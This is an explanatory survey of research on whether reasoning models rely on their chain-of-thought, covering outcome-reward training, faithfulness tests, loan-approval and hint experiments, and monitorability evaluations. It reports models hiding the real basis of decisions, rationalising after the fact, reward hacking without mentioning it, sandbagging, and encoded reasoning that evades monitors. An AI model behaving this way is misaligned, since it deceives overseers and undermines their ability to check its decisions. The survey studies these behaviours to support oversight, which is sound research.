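# Training incentives and whether a language model uses its chain-of-thought

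## What it means for a model to use its reasoning

A chain-of-thought (CoT), also called a trace, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer, usually a series of steps that read like someone working the problem out. Early systems wrote one only when the prompt asked for it. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long traces by default, and these models do much better on hard mathematics, science and programming problems with a trace than without one. Traces also look useful for oversight, since a person or a second model can check them for errors or bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this opportunity as fragile and urges developers to preserve it.

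Reading a trace in this way makes most sense if the model used the trace to reach its answer, which it may not have done. A pupil who has looked up the answer at the back of the book can still fill a page with correct working. A trace is load-bearing when the answer causally depends on it, so that changing the trace changes the answer. Faithfulness is a broader notion, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A load-bearing trace can still be unfaithful, for instance if it contains half of the computation and omits the half that would have worried a reader.

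### Two routes from question to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far, passes it through a fixed stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from the positions before it.

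When a model produces its answer, it can attend to both the question and the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes from the question, or prompt (P), to the answer (A). On the mediated route, P → C → A, the question shapes the trace (C) and the trace shapes the answer. On the direct route, P → A, the network computes the answer from the question without relying on the content of the trace. The architecture allows a single answer to draw on both routes.

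A model can do only so much computation without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that information inside the network moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Writing a token is the one way to bring a result from the later layers back to the first, where a new round of computation can start from it. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues thus distinguish tasks on which a model fails unless it writes out its reasoning from easier tasks on which it merely tends to write it out. On the easier tasks, the model may use the trace fully, partly or not at all, and a reader can't tell which from the trace's appearance.

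### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that can already predict text and trains it on chosen examples of questions and good responses. Each update raises the probability of the tokens in the example's reasoning trace and answer. This can teach a model to write traces like those in the examples without making its answers depend on them.

In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a question, a grader scores the response, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with something close to a pure outcome reward. A program checked the model's mathematics answers against known solutions, or ran its code against test cases. A further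 reward covered formatting, mainly whether the reasoning was between the right tags. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer although no reward depended on length.

Guo and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of responses, and each response receives an "advantage":

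advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while other terms in the objective limit how much the model changes. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct, and each correct response earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often sample far more responses per question with GRPO than with older methods because each response is judged only against the others in its group.

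Under outcome supervision, every token in a response receives the same advantage. The decisive step in a trace, a pointless digression and the answer all get +1.73. A correct response gets the same advantage even if its answer did not depend on the trace.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues break the idea of a faithful trace into three conditions, two about information and one about cause.

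- **Sufficiency:** the trace determines the answer. Formally H(A|C), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the trace is given, is low.
- **Completeness:** the question adds nothing to the trace about the answer. Formally I(P;A|C), the further information that the question carries about the answer once the trace is given, is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** an intervention on the trace changes the answer.

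Suppose a model is asked what four pens and a notebook cost if pens are 3 dollars each and a notebook is 5. It writes "4 × 3 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17" and answers 17. The trace is sufficient, because someone who saw only the trace would also answer 17. It is also complete, because going back to the question would tell that reader nothing more about the answer. An experimenter then edits the trace to read "4 × 3 = 13, and 13 + 5 = 18", and the model still answers 17. This shows that the original trace was not necessary, at least under this edit.

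Conversely, a trace can be necessary without being sufficient or complete. Suppose the trace is only "4 × 3 = 12" and the model adds 5 for the notebook as it answers. Changing the 12 to 13 changes the answer from 17 to 18, so the answer depends on the trace. But a reader who hasn't seen the question can't get from 12 to 17.

Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent, which is slightly too strong for the definitions as written. Since I(P;A|C) equals H(A|C) minus H(A|P,C), a trace that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is automatically complete. Sufficiency and completeness can still diverge in their measurements, because they estimate sufficiency with an outside model that reads the trace, and the other two conditions partly from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. The important point here is that necessity is independent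 of the other two. Unedited transcripts cannot establish necessity, however many there are, because the route through the trace and the route around it may have led to the same answer every time. Testing for it requires changing the trace and observing the effect.

### Tests that interfere with the trace

Most of the standard tests of whether a model uses its reasoning date from 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the traces of a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and asked for the answer. They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the assistant continue from there. They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots to find out whether the extra tokens helped only by giving the network more room to compute. They also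 paraphrased the trace, in case the exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss. Removing the whole trace gives a forced answer, in which the model must respond immediately.

The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of grade-school and elementary science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Greater reliance on the trace did not always bring a greater gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the model relied on its trace more than on any benchmark except AQuA, but gained only about one percentage point. Replacing the trace with dots brought no improvement and paraphrasing it did little harm, so for this model neither extra computation nor information hidden in the wording explained the benefit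 of a trace.

Lanham and colleagues' best-remembered finding is that larger models can rely less on their reasoning traces. They compared the answers that a family of models gave with and without a trace. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the trace changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, models of any given size also relied less on the trace when the sums were easier. The natural interpretation is that a stronger model can solve more of a problem without writing out its reasoning. These measurements are out of date, because the models had no reinforcement learning on long reasoning and their traces averaged four sentences, but the tests are still used.

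The size comparison rests on how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models and partly reproduced the trend. But weak models often gave the same answer twice because they favoured a particular answer letter, whatever the question. When Bentham and colleagues corrected for this bias, the measure followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), and they doubted that it measured faithfulness at all.

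No correction for letters will fix a more basic problem. A correct forced answer shows that the model can answer directly, but not that it does so when a trace is available. Someone who can do 17 × 6 in their head may still read the result off the paper in front of them. To find out which they do, we have to put a wrong number on the paper and see whether they repeat it.

If a model's answer doesn't change after a mistake is planted in its trace, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read it, noticed the error and repaired it. *CRoS* (2026) observes that cutting a trace short removes information along with whatever causal role the text had. Such tests can work tolerably as measurements but poorly as training targets. *CRoS* reports that rewards based on truncation led to shorter, less informative traces, and that a reward based on planted errors led to less exploration and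 self-correction.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tools to much longer traces. It interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at successive points and forced an answer. It then compared how fast these forced answers converged on the model's eventual answer with how fast a second model could identify that answer from the same partial trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.505 on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and by only 0.010 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. On the recall questions, the model could usually give its eventual answer near the start of the trace, but it kept reasoning as though it could not. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 against 0.185, so how sharply easy and hard questions differ may depend partly on the model.

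A model can also use the early part of a trace but not the rest. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates a point in each trace after which truncation no longer affects the answer. The text after that point often includes passages that appear to recheck or challenge the result, but these had little or no influence on the final answer.

### Three ways a trace can mislead

An idle trace is only one possible problem. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) distinguishes three "pathologies". In post-hoc rationalisation, the model reaches its answer before the trace or early in it, and the rest of the trace justifies that answer. In encoded reasoning, the model relies on the trace, but the trace carries information in a private code that its plain meaning does not convey. In internalised reasoning, the model computes inside the network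 while it writes the trace, and the words could be about something unrelated. The presence of a trace can therefore matter even when its content does not, and a test that only deletes the trace would not detect this.

Liu and colleagues therefore use three measures. Each compares the probability of the model's original answer before and after a change: removing the trace (necessity), rewording it (paraphrasability), or swapping in an equally long trace from an unrelated task (substantivity). The necessity score, for instance, is

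(log p_original − log p_without) ÷ −(log p_original + log p_without)

where the two probabilities are those of the answer with the trace and without it. A drop from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a score of about 0.91, and no drop gives zero. The scale behaves oddly near certainty. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 scores about 0.83, although the model would nearly always have given the same answer anyway. A high score on its own is thus weak evidence that a trace is load-bearing, and it is fortunate that Liu and colleagues mainly track how the scores shift as a model acquires a known fault.

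To do that, they built models with known faults. They started with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples for each of three puzzles: rearranging binary strings, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. Another small model scored at most 18% on these puzzles without a reasoning trace and at least 92.5% with one. For the post-hoc version, the prompt included the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to go with it. For the encoded version, a codebook replaced digits and key terms, so that in the island puzzle 1 became "minnow" and 5 became "shark". For the internalised version, the trace contained reasoning about a different puzzle, followed by the right answer to the original one. They also fine-tuned a model on ordinary traces as a comparison without these faults.

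Each measure detected the fault it was designed for. Necessity fell in the post-hoc model, rewording hurt the encoded model, and the internalised model became less sensitive to a swapped trace. Some signals were steadier than others. The effect of rewording was clearest early in training and faded later, notably on the island puzzle. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to train the encoded and internalised models without losing accuracy, which may have made some of the scores less clear.

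The post-hoc check was easy because removing the trace left the correct answer in the prompt, and a model that only has to copy a number hardly needs to reason. A model that has learned to work out the answer directly, without being given it, is harder to detect. An outcome reward could produce such a model, since all three faulty models gave correct answers and a grader that checked only the answers would not have penalized any of them.

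## A loan-approval rule learned without the reasoning

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model to approve or reject loan applications and rewarded it for following a rule that the prompt never mentioned. They wanted to know whether the model would write down the rule after learning it.

The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each application was for a $5,000 loan and listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main version, the right answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. On average, half the applicants were Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would be right about half the time. Expenses were usually within one or two thousand dollars of income, so most applicants' finances didn't clearly favor approval or rejection.

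Arditi and colleagues prompted the model to act as a loan officer, judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, write a step-by-step analysis and then give a recommendation. They trained it with GRPO, sampling eight responses per application. A correct recommendation earned 2 points, and using the required tags and giving a valid answer earned up to 1 more. The reward did not depend on the content of the analysis.

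The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% afterwards, typically in an opening recap of the application. A rule favouring Americans instead gave essentially the same results.

In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the model instead assessed the same finances differently. Both applicants were 65-year-old male administrators with a bachelor's degree, an income of $63,265 and expenses of $64,355. The model called the Canadian's deficit too small to be a major concern and his loan small compared with his income. It wrote that the American had a relatively high risk of default and called the same loan a significant portion of his income. It also gave the American's deficit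 as $1,190, when it was $1,090.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a much weaker effect of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Over 2,500 loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. It did not cite religion in either case.

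### Sensible and counterintuitive rules

A chat model may avoid giving nationality as a reason for refusing a loan. Arditi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned all of them except a rule to approve only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response mentioned the attribute and whether it used the attribute to justify the recommendation.

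The model often mentioned an attribute without giving it as a reason for its decision. When the rule depended on gender, the share of responses that mentioned gender rose from about 75% to about 98%, but the model still rarely gave gender as a reason. Across the rules, the share of responses that gave the attribute as a reason changed only modestly, rising for some rules and falling for others. It stayed fairly low for most rules, and the clear exception was the rule to approve applicants whose income exceeded their expenses.

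The direction of the change depended on how the model reasoned before training. For each rule, Arditi and colleagues measured the correlation between using the attribute in the reasoning and getting the right answer. Training tended to make the model give the attribute as a reason more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative.

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, explains the pattern by comparing two opposite rules about net income. If the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, an untrained model that mentions an applicant's surplus will probably approve and be right, so training reinforces the remark. If the rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income, the same remark leads to the wrong answer, so training makes it less likely. The model does better under this second rule if it skips the finances, or plays down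 the deficit and dwells on the applicant's master's degree, so training reinforces those traces. An untrained model is very unlikely to argue that people deserve a loan because they spend more than they earn, so training has almost no such reasoning to reinforce.

These rates probably overstate how faithful the traces are. After training on the negative-income rule, the model still discussed net income very often. It described a surplus of $90 as leaving little room for more debt and a deficit of $940 as not significant. The judge counted such responses as using net income. That was correct for each response alone, but the judge read them one at a time and could not detect that the standard changed between them. Arditi and colleagues call this part of their results preliminary.

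### Does the answer still depend on the trace?

Biddulph uses the term "vestigial reasoning" for text that training reinforced because it accompanied rewarded answers, though the model does not need it. The name comes from vestigial organs, which evolution leaves in place after they have lost their function. Biddulph predicted that the trained loan model would answer much the same without its trace, and Arditi tested this. When forced to answer without the trace, the model followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% of the time with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

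Biddulph concluded that the model's reasoning was vestigial, because the model could do the work internally "most of the time". The results support a weaker conclusion. Guessing gives 50%, so the model scores 49.5 points above chance when it writes its reasoning. The forced answers score 23.6 and 31.3 points above chance, or about 48% and 63% of that margin.

Biddulph attributes the loss to an unfamiliar format. Training never required the model to answer immediately, so it might do this badly even if it had learned to apply the rule internally. This is plausible, and changing the prompt alone recovered 7.7 points. But Biddulph did not test whether the format also explains the remaining 18.2 points, and the model may have needed its trace to decide those applications.

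An experiment in the original study suggests that the model did use the trace. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose traces did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in each application, kept the trace word for word, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. For example, the model usually approved an American's application when given a trace written for a Canadian. If the trace had no effect, nearly all of the recommendations would have changed. The recommendation therefore depended on the trace in most cases, even though the trace did not state the real reason for the decision.

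Commenters on *Do models say what they learn?* questioned how much this shows. One points out that the traces tend to end with something close to a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay on time, so a model that has just written this will naturally recommend approval. Another argues that the model decides before it writes, and that the trace is a "cache" from which it can conveniently read the decision back. On this view, with longer training or noisier traces, the model would learn to stop relying on the trace and use only the nationality in the prompt.

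Arditi accepted the description of the trace as a cache and ran two more tests. In the first, the model could add to the old trace before it answered, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. In one case it added only a sentence saying that the applicant's income was relatively high, and switched from rejection to approval. In the second test, Arditi deleted the latter half of each trace and let the model continue from there. Only about 37% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually changed its recommendation to match the new nationality once it had enough room to write.

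All of these results make sense if the model applies the rule mainly while it writes its analysis. The applicant's nationality would determine how favourable the analysis is, and the analysis would then determine the recommendation. Training could easily have produced this. If the untrained model already tended to follow its own analysis, then rewarding approvals of Canadians would reinforce favourable analyses of Canadians. The forced answers show that the model can also apply the rule without an analysis, though less reliably.

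"Vestigial" therefore describes the stated reasons better than it describes the whole trace. Biddulph allows that a model might put an indicator of nationality in its trace and read it back at the end, but regards this as internal reasoning "with extra steps". That is a fair account of where the model applies the rule, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the text useless, since the answer changes when the text does.

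Arditi and colleagues compare their result with an earlier loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the rewritten version alone. It learned to write flattering descriptions of applicants of one nationality and unflattering ones of applicants of the other. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, the model could also have looked back at the original application when deciding, but it mostly did not.

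A reader's comment on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a clearer case of a model not using its written reasoning. The reader trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding it for getting more money and penalising it for openly planning to lie. The model learned to inflate the figures in the prompt while writing innocent traces, and it kept inflating them even when the reader deleted the whole trace. However, the comment gives no numerical results, and the reward depended on what the model wrote in its trace as well as on the outcome.

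### When using the trace pays

A simplified model makes the incentive explicit. Let d be the success rate of the direct route and m the success rate of the route through the trace, and suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. A model that answers at once earns d on average. A model that writes a trace and ignores it also earns d. A model that writes a trace and uses it earns m. The incentive to use the trace is therefore

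m − d

If accuracy with the trace (m) is 0.98 and accuracy without it (d) is also 0.98, using the trace adds nothing to the expected reward. If d is 0.90, the trace adds 0.08, or eight more right answers in every hundred. If d is 0.40, as it might be on a task with too many steps to do internally, the trace adds 0.58. Even then, the reward favours traces that lead to right answers, whether or not they give the real reasons, so a loan analysis that only passes along a verdict can receive the full m.

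This model leaves out a lot. A network can combine the two routes, and may do better with both than with either alone. Training also changes d and m. Finally, the model has no penalty on length, which would favour answering immediately over writing a trace and ignoring it.

The loan experiment also shows that d is hard to measure. A forced answer measures how well the model answers without a trace now, and it might do much better with practice at answering directly. The forced answers put d at 0.74 or 0.81, against an m of 0.995. If those values of d were right, the model would have a real incentive to keep using its trace. But the rule only requires looking up a single word, which a 7-billion-parameter model could almost certainly learn to do directly.

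Training a model to answer directly is one way to find out how high d can go. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model less than half the size of the one in the loan experiment, to reason before answering on various puzzle-like tasks. They then trained separate copies to answer the same tasks at once, with the other settings unchanged. They also scored the reasoning traces at the end of training by how much cutting a trace short changed the model's prediction, and by how often an outside model gave the same answer from a trace with the question as without it.

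On tasks where both scores ended low, the models trained to reason finished with average accuracy 0.053 lower than the models trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one score ended high, they finished 0.18 higher. This roughly matches the simplified model's prediction that models rely less on the trace when reasoning brings no gain. However, the comparison is across different tasks, and the second score measures how clear a trace is to an outsider, not whether the model used it.

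Written reasoning makes a far bigger difference on competition mathematics. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two modes of Qwen3-8B, which can either reason at length before answering or skip that stage. It solved 74% of AIME problems with the reasoning stage and 17% without it. If anything, 17% is too high an estimate of d, because the model still wrote solutions of about 2,700 tokens without the separate reasoning stage.

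Zhu and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model in the mode that skips the reasoning stage, rewarding right answers. Accuracy rose to 43%, the average response grew to about 7,200 tokens, and the model used far more phrases typical of its long reasoning, such as "wait" and "let me check". Among responses to the same question, those GRPO reinforced tended to look more like the model's long reasoning. Where writing out the work helped this much, rewarding right answers was enough to bring it back, even though the prompt had turned off the reasoning stage.

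The opposite extreme is a model with no room to improve. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write short rationales between the words of ordinary text, to help it predict what came next. They note that these rationales offer, in principle, no advantage over an optimal language model, which already predicts the text correctly. For such a model d is as high as it can be, so m − d cannot be positive. Real models fall short of this, and in the experiments the rationales helped most with words that were difficult to predict. But as a model gets better at answering a kind of question directly, it has less to gain from reasoning about it in writing.

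### Why idle text survives

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely without isolating what made them score well, so it can leave in text that does nothing for the answer. Biddulph had expected training to remove such text, and later attributed the mistake to overestimating reinforcement learning.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the difficulty a credit assignment problem, since a single reward at the end has to supervise many tokens. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If four of the eight responses to a loan application are right, and all eight are in the correct format, the advantage is +1 for the right responses and −1 for the wrong ones. A sentence about the applicant's stable job gets +1 whenever it appears in a right response, whether or not it contributed to the answer.

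Training does not reinforce all idle text. If an idle sentence appears equally often in right and wrong responses, training neither encourages nor removes it, because the gains and losses cancel on average. The sentence becomes more common if it tends to accompany right answers, and rarer if it tends to accompany wrong ones. Biddulph therefore suggests that people looking at a trace from a trained model ask why similar traces went along with high reward during training. Unlike asking how the trace helps the model, this question does not assume that the trace helps.

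Other features of the loan experiment may also have helped preserve the analysis. The prompt included an instruction to write one, and the formatting reward favoured responses that put their reasoning in the right tags. The training objective discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, which included writing such analyses.

A model may use only part of its trace. In reply to a question about long proofs, Biddulph imagines a model that can do lines 1 to 5 of a 20-line proof in one internal step, lines 6 to 10 in another, and so on, but still writes out all 20. Some lines would then carry results forward, and the model wouldn't use the lines between them. Biddulph offered this as a guess, but it would explain how a model could need a trace without using much of it.

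### The race between explicit and internal solutions

A model can learn the loan rule explicitly, by writing that the applicant is Canadian and should therefore get the loan, or internally, without stating it. Biddulph describes training as a race between these two solutions. Early on, stating the rule would lead the model to the right answer, so responses that state it would receive more reward than average and become more common. Meanwhile, training strengthens the internal solution. Once the model succeeds just as often without stating the rule, training no longer makes stating it more common.

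In the loan experiment, the explicit solution hardly entered the race. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning:

change per batch = learning constant × prevalence × average advantage

Prevalence here means how common the behaviour already is. The report also derives an equation for how fast the reward should rise. With the learning constant fitted on a single run, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

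At the start of training, a trace in which the loan model argued from Canadian nationality to approval would have had an average advantage close to +1, about the highest possible. But the untrained model almost never wrote such traces, so the product of their prevalence and advantage was close to zero. Arditi and colleagues also point out, without the formula, that training can hardly reinforce a way of reasoning that never appears.

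This suggests that making the explicit solution more common beforehand should change the result. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced it. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded following misleading hints. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a hint without revealing it, compared with 88% for a model without the initial fine-tuning. The fine-tuning greatly changed what the model mentioned, but this result doesn't show whether its answers depended on the acknowledgements.

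*Physics of RL* (2026) describes a similar race mathematically, though it is about whether models come to reason about the reward itself. Each response takes one of two routes. The more successful route becomes more common, and each route improves faster the more often the model takes it. A route that starts out rare can still win if it is successful enough at the start compared with the other, or if it improves quickly enough to catch up. The post's assumptions are deliberately crude, and it describes them as possibly unrealistic, but they show why an early lead can matter so much. In the loan experiment, the model practiced almost entirely on responses that did not state the rule.

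The race between explicit and internal reasoning ends when there is little reward left to gain. If all eight responses to an application are right, they all get an advantage of zero, so the reward favours none of them. At 99.5% accuracy, this would happen on about 96% of applications. Whatever mixture of the two the model uses by then will tend to persist, or become "ossified", as Biddulph puts it.

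By the same arithmetic, learning to ignore its trace and look only at nationality could raise the loan model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and the reward could push the model that way on only about one application in 25. In this setting, the model might well keep relying for a long time on a trace it could do without, despite the prediction that longer training would teach it to ignore the trace.

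## What rewarding answers does to reasoning over a training run

The loan model learned one simple rule in a short training run. Developers train frontier models for much longer and on far more varied problems. Over such a run, a model's answers could come to depend more on its trace as it learns to use the trace on problems it can't solve directly, or less as it learns to solve more of those problems directly. Researchers have mostly tracked this indirectly, by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the trace mentions it.

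### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave test questions to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were right and some were deliberately wrong. For one kind of hint, the team told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. For another, they hid the answer in fake metadata attached to the question. For a more worrying kind, they told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system, gave it the answer, and let it decide whether to use that answer.

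The team first checked that the models used the hints, then counted how often their traces mentioned them. Claude mentioned the hints 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more worrying hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that didn't mention the hints were on average substantially longer than those that did, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

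With a mention rate of 25%, the model may still have used the other 75% of traces to reach its answers. Those traces are incomplete explanations, because they leave out something that influenced the answer. But suppose a hint points to C, and the model argues for C in its trace and then answers C because of that argument. The answer depends on the trace, even though the trace doesn't show where the idea came from. The loan model behaved much like this when the experimenters switched the nationality and kept the trace. The equivalent test here would be to delete the hint, keep the trace, and see whether the model still answers C.

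Anthropic's team suspected that when a trace didn't mention the hint, the model often hadn't used the trace to reach its answer. They thought the questions might have been too easy to need one. If training on harder problems taught a model to rely on its trace, the model might also become more likely to write down whatever influenced it, including hints.

### An early gain that levels off

Anthropic trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on challenging math and coding problems with an outcome reward. Throughout training, the team measured how often the model mentioned hints on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and GPQA, a set of science questions.

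The mention rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training. If the early gains ended at those plateaus, the starting rates were about 17% and 14%, so training added roughly 11 and 6 percentage points.

The reward didn't depend on whether the model mentioned a hint, so the rise was a side effect, and there was no particular reason for it to continue. The plateau is also weak evidence of what the model did on its training problems. It may have come to depend heavily on its trace for hard mathematics while still taking the answer to a multiple-choice question straight from a hint. Anthropic lists a related limitation of the study, that the test questions weren't hard enough to require a trace, and notes that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning.

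A second experiment deliberately used a faulty reward, which models earned by following wrong hints. Exploiting such a fault is known as reward hacking. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The race between explicit and internal solutions in the loan experiment would also explain why they rarely mentioned it, since copying a letter from the prompt takes hardly any computation. Jia and colleagues report a similar outcome in arithmetic problems with planted hints.

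The traces in this experiment were misleading in at least two ways. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model is asked which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity raises the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish. It writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint, though it could still have used that argument to reach its answer. In another example, the model favours the correct option and then switches to the hinted one with no justification. The reasoning before the switch can't have produced the final answer, because it supported a different option.

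Outcome rewards don't always make models mention such exploits less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the reward process could see the model's thoughts. The share of reward hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward process couldn't see the thoughts, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. In this setting, the drop in mentions seems to have come from pressure on the chain of thought rather than from rewarding answers.

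### Predicting behaviour from the trace

A much broader set of tests gives a more favourable picture. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises a study by Guan and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, which used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitorability here means how well one model, the monitor, can predict something of interest about another model's behaviour.

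Some evaluations add a hint or other influence to the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that needs a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would score zero.

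OpenAI tracked this score over two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability increased in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that training at that scale did not materially degrade monitorability, but noted that it had only two data points and that much larger runs might do harm. It also gave reasons to expect harm. Limits on length encourage a model to reason less, and a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-reward answers. Monitorability could also drift because of noise in the training updates.

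One chart did appear to show a late decline, on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to hide what it knows. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, attribute the decline to sampling error. The score counts only problems on which the instruction to underperform seems to increase wrong answers. Late in the run this effect had shrunk towards zero, and many of the remaining problems qualified only because the model happened to make more mistakes in one batch of samples than in another. Those mistakes were not deliberate, so their traces contained no evidence of sandbagging for a monitor to find.

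The correction splits the samples for each problem, using 60% to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of problems pass the first check, which is too few to report a score. This removes the apparent decline, but it also leaves no evidence that monitorability of sandbagging held steady for the rest of the run.

Guan and colleagues also defend measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication might leave the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its trace, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the computation. Measuring monitorability is sensible for oversight, but a high score needn't show that the answer depends on the trace. A model could write that it will go along with the professor and then take the answer directly from the professor's remark in the prompt. The monitor would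 predict the model's behaviour perfectly, even though deleting the trace wouldn't change the answer.

### Where the early gain comes from

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied the early rise using smaller models that others can inspect. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both of which already wrote long traces, with GRPO for 800 steps. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for format. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science, or instruction following (where a program checks whether the response obeys stated constraints), and other copies on mixtures.

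Most tests included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and a 32-billion-parameter monitor model judged whether the trace revealed the hint's influence. The version of g-mean² used in these tests adjusts for how often a model would pick the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose a model picks that answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. The hint accounts for 75% of the hinted answers given when it is present ((0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80). If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 30% of those answers, the detection rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40. With no false alarms, g-mean² is also 0.40.

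Averaged over the two models, and over the science, code and some of the general tests, the gains were:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

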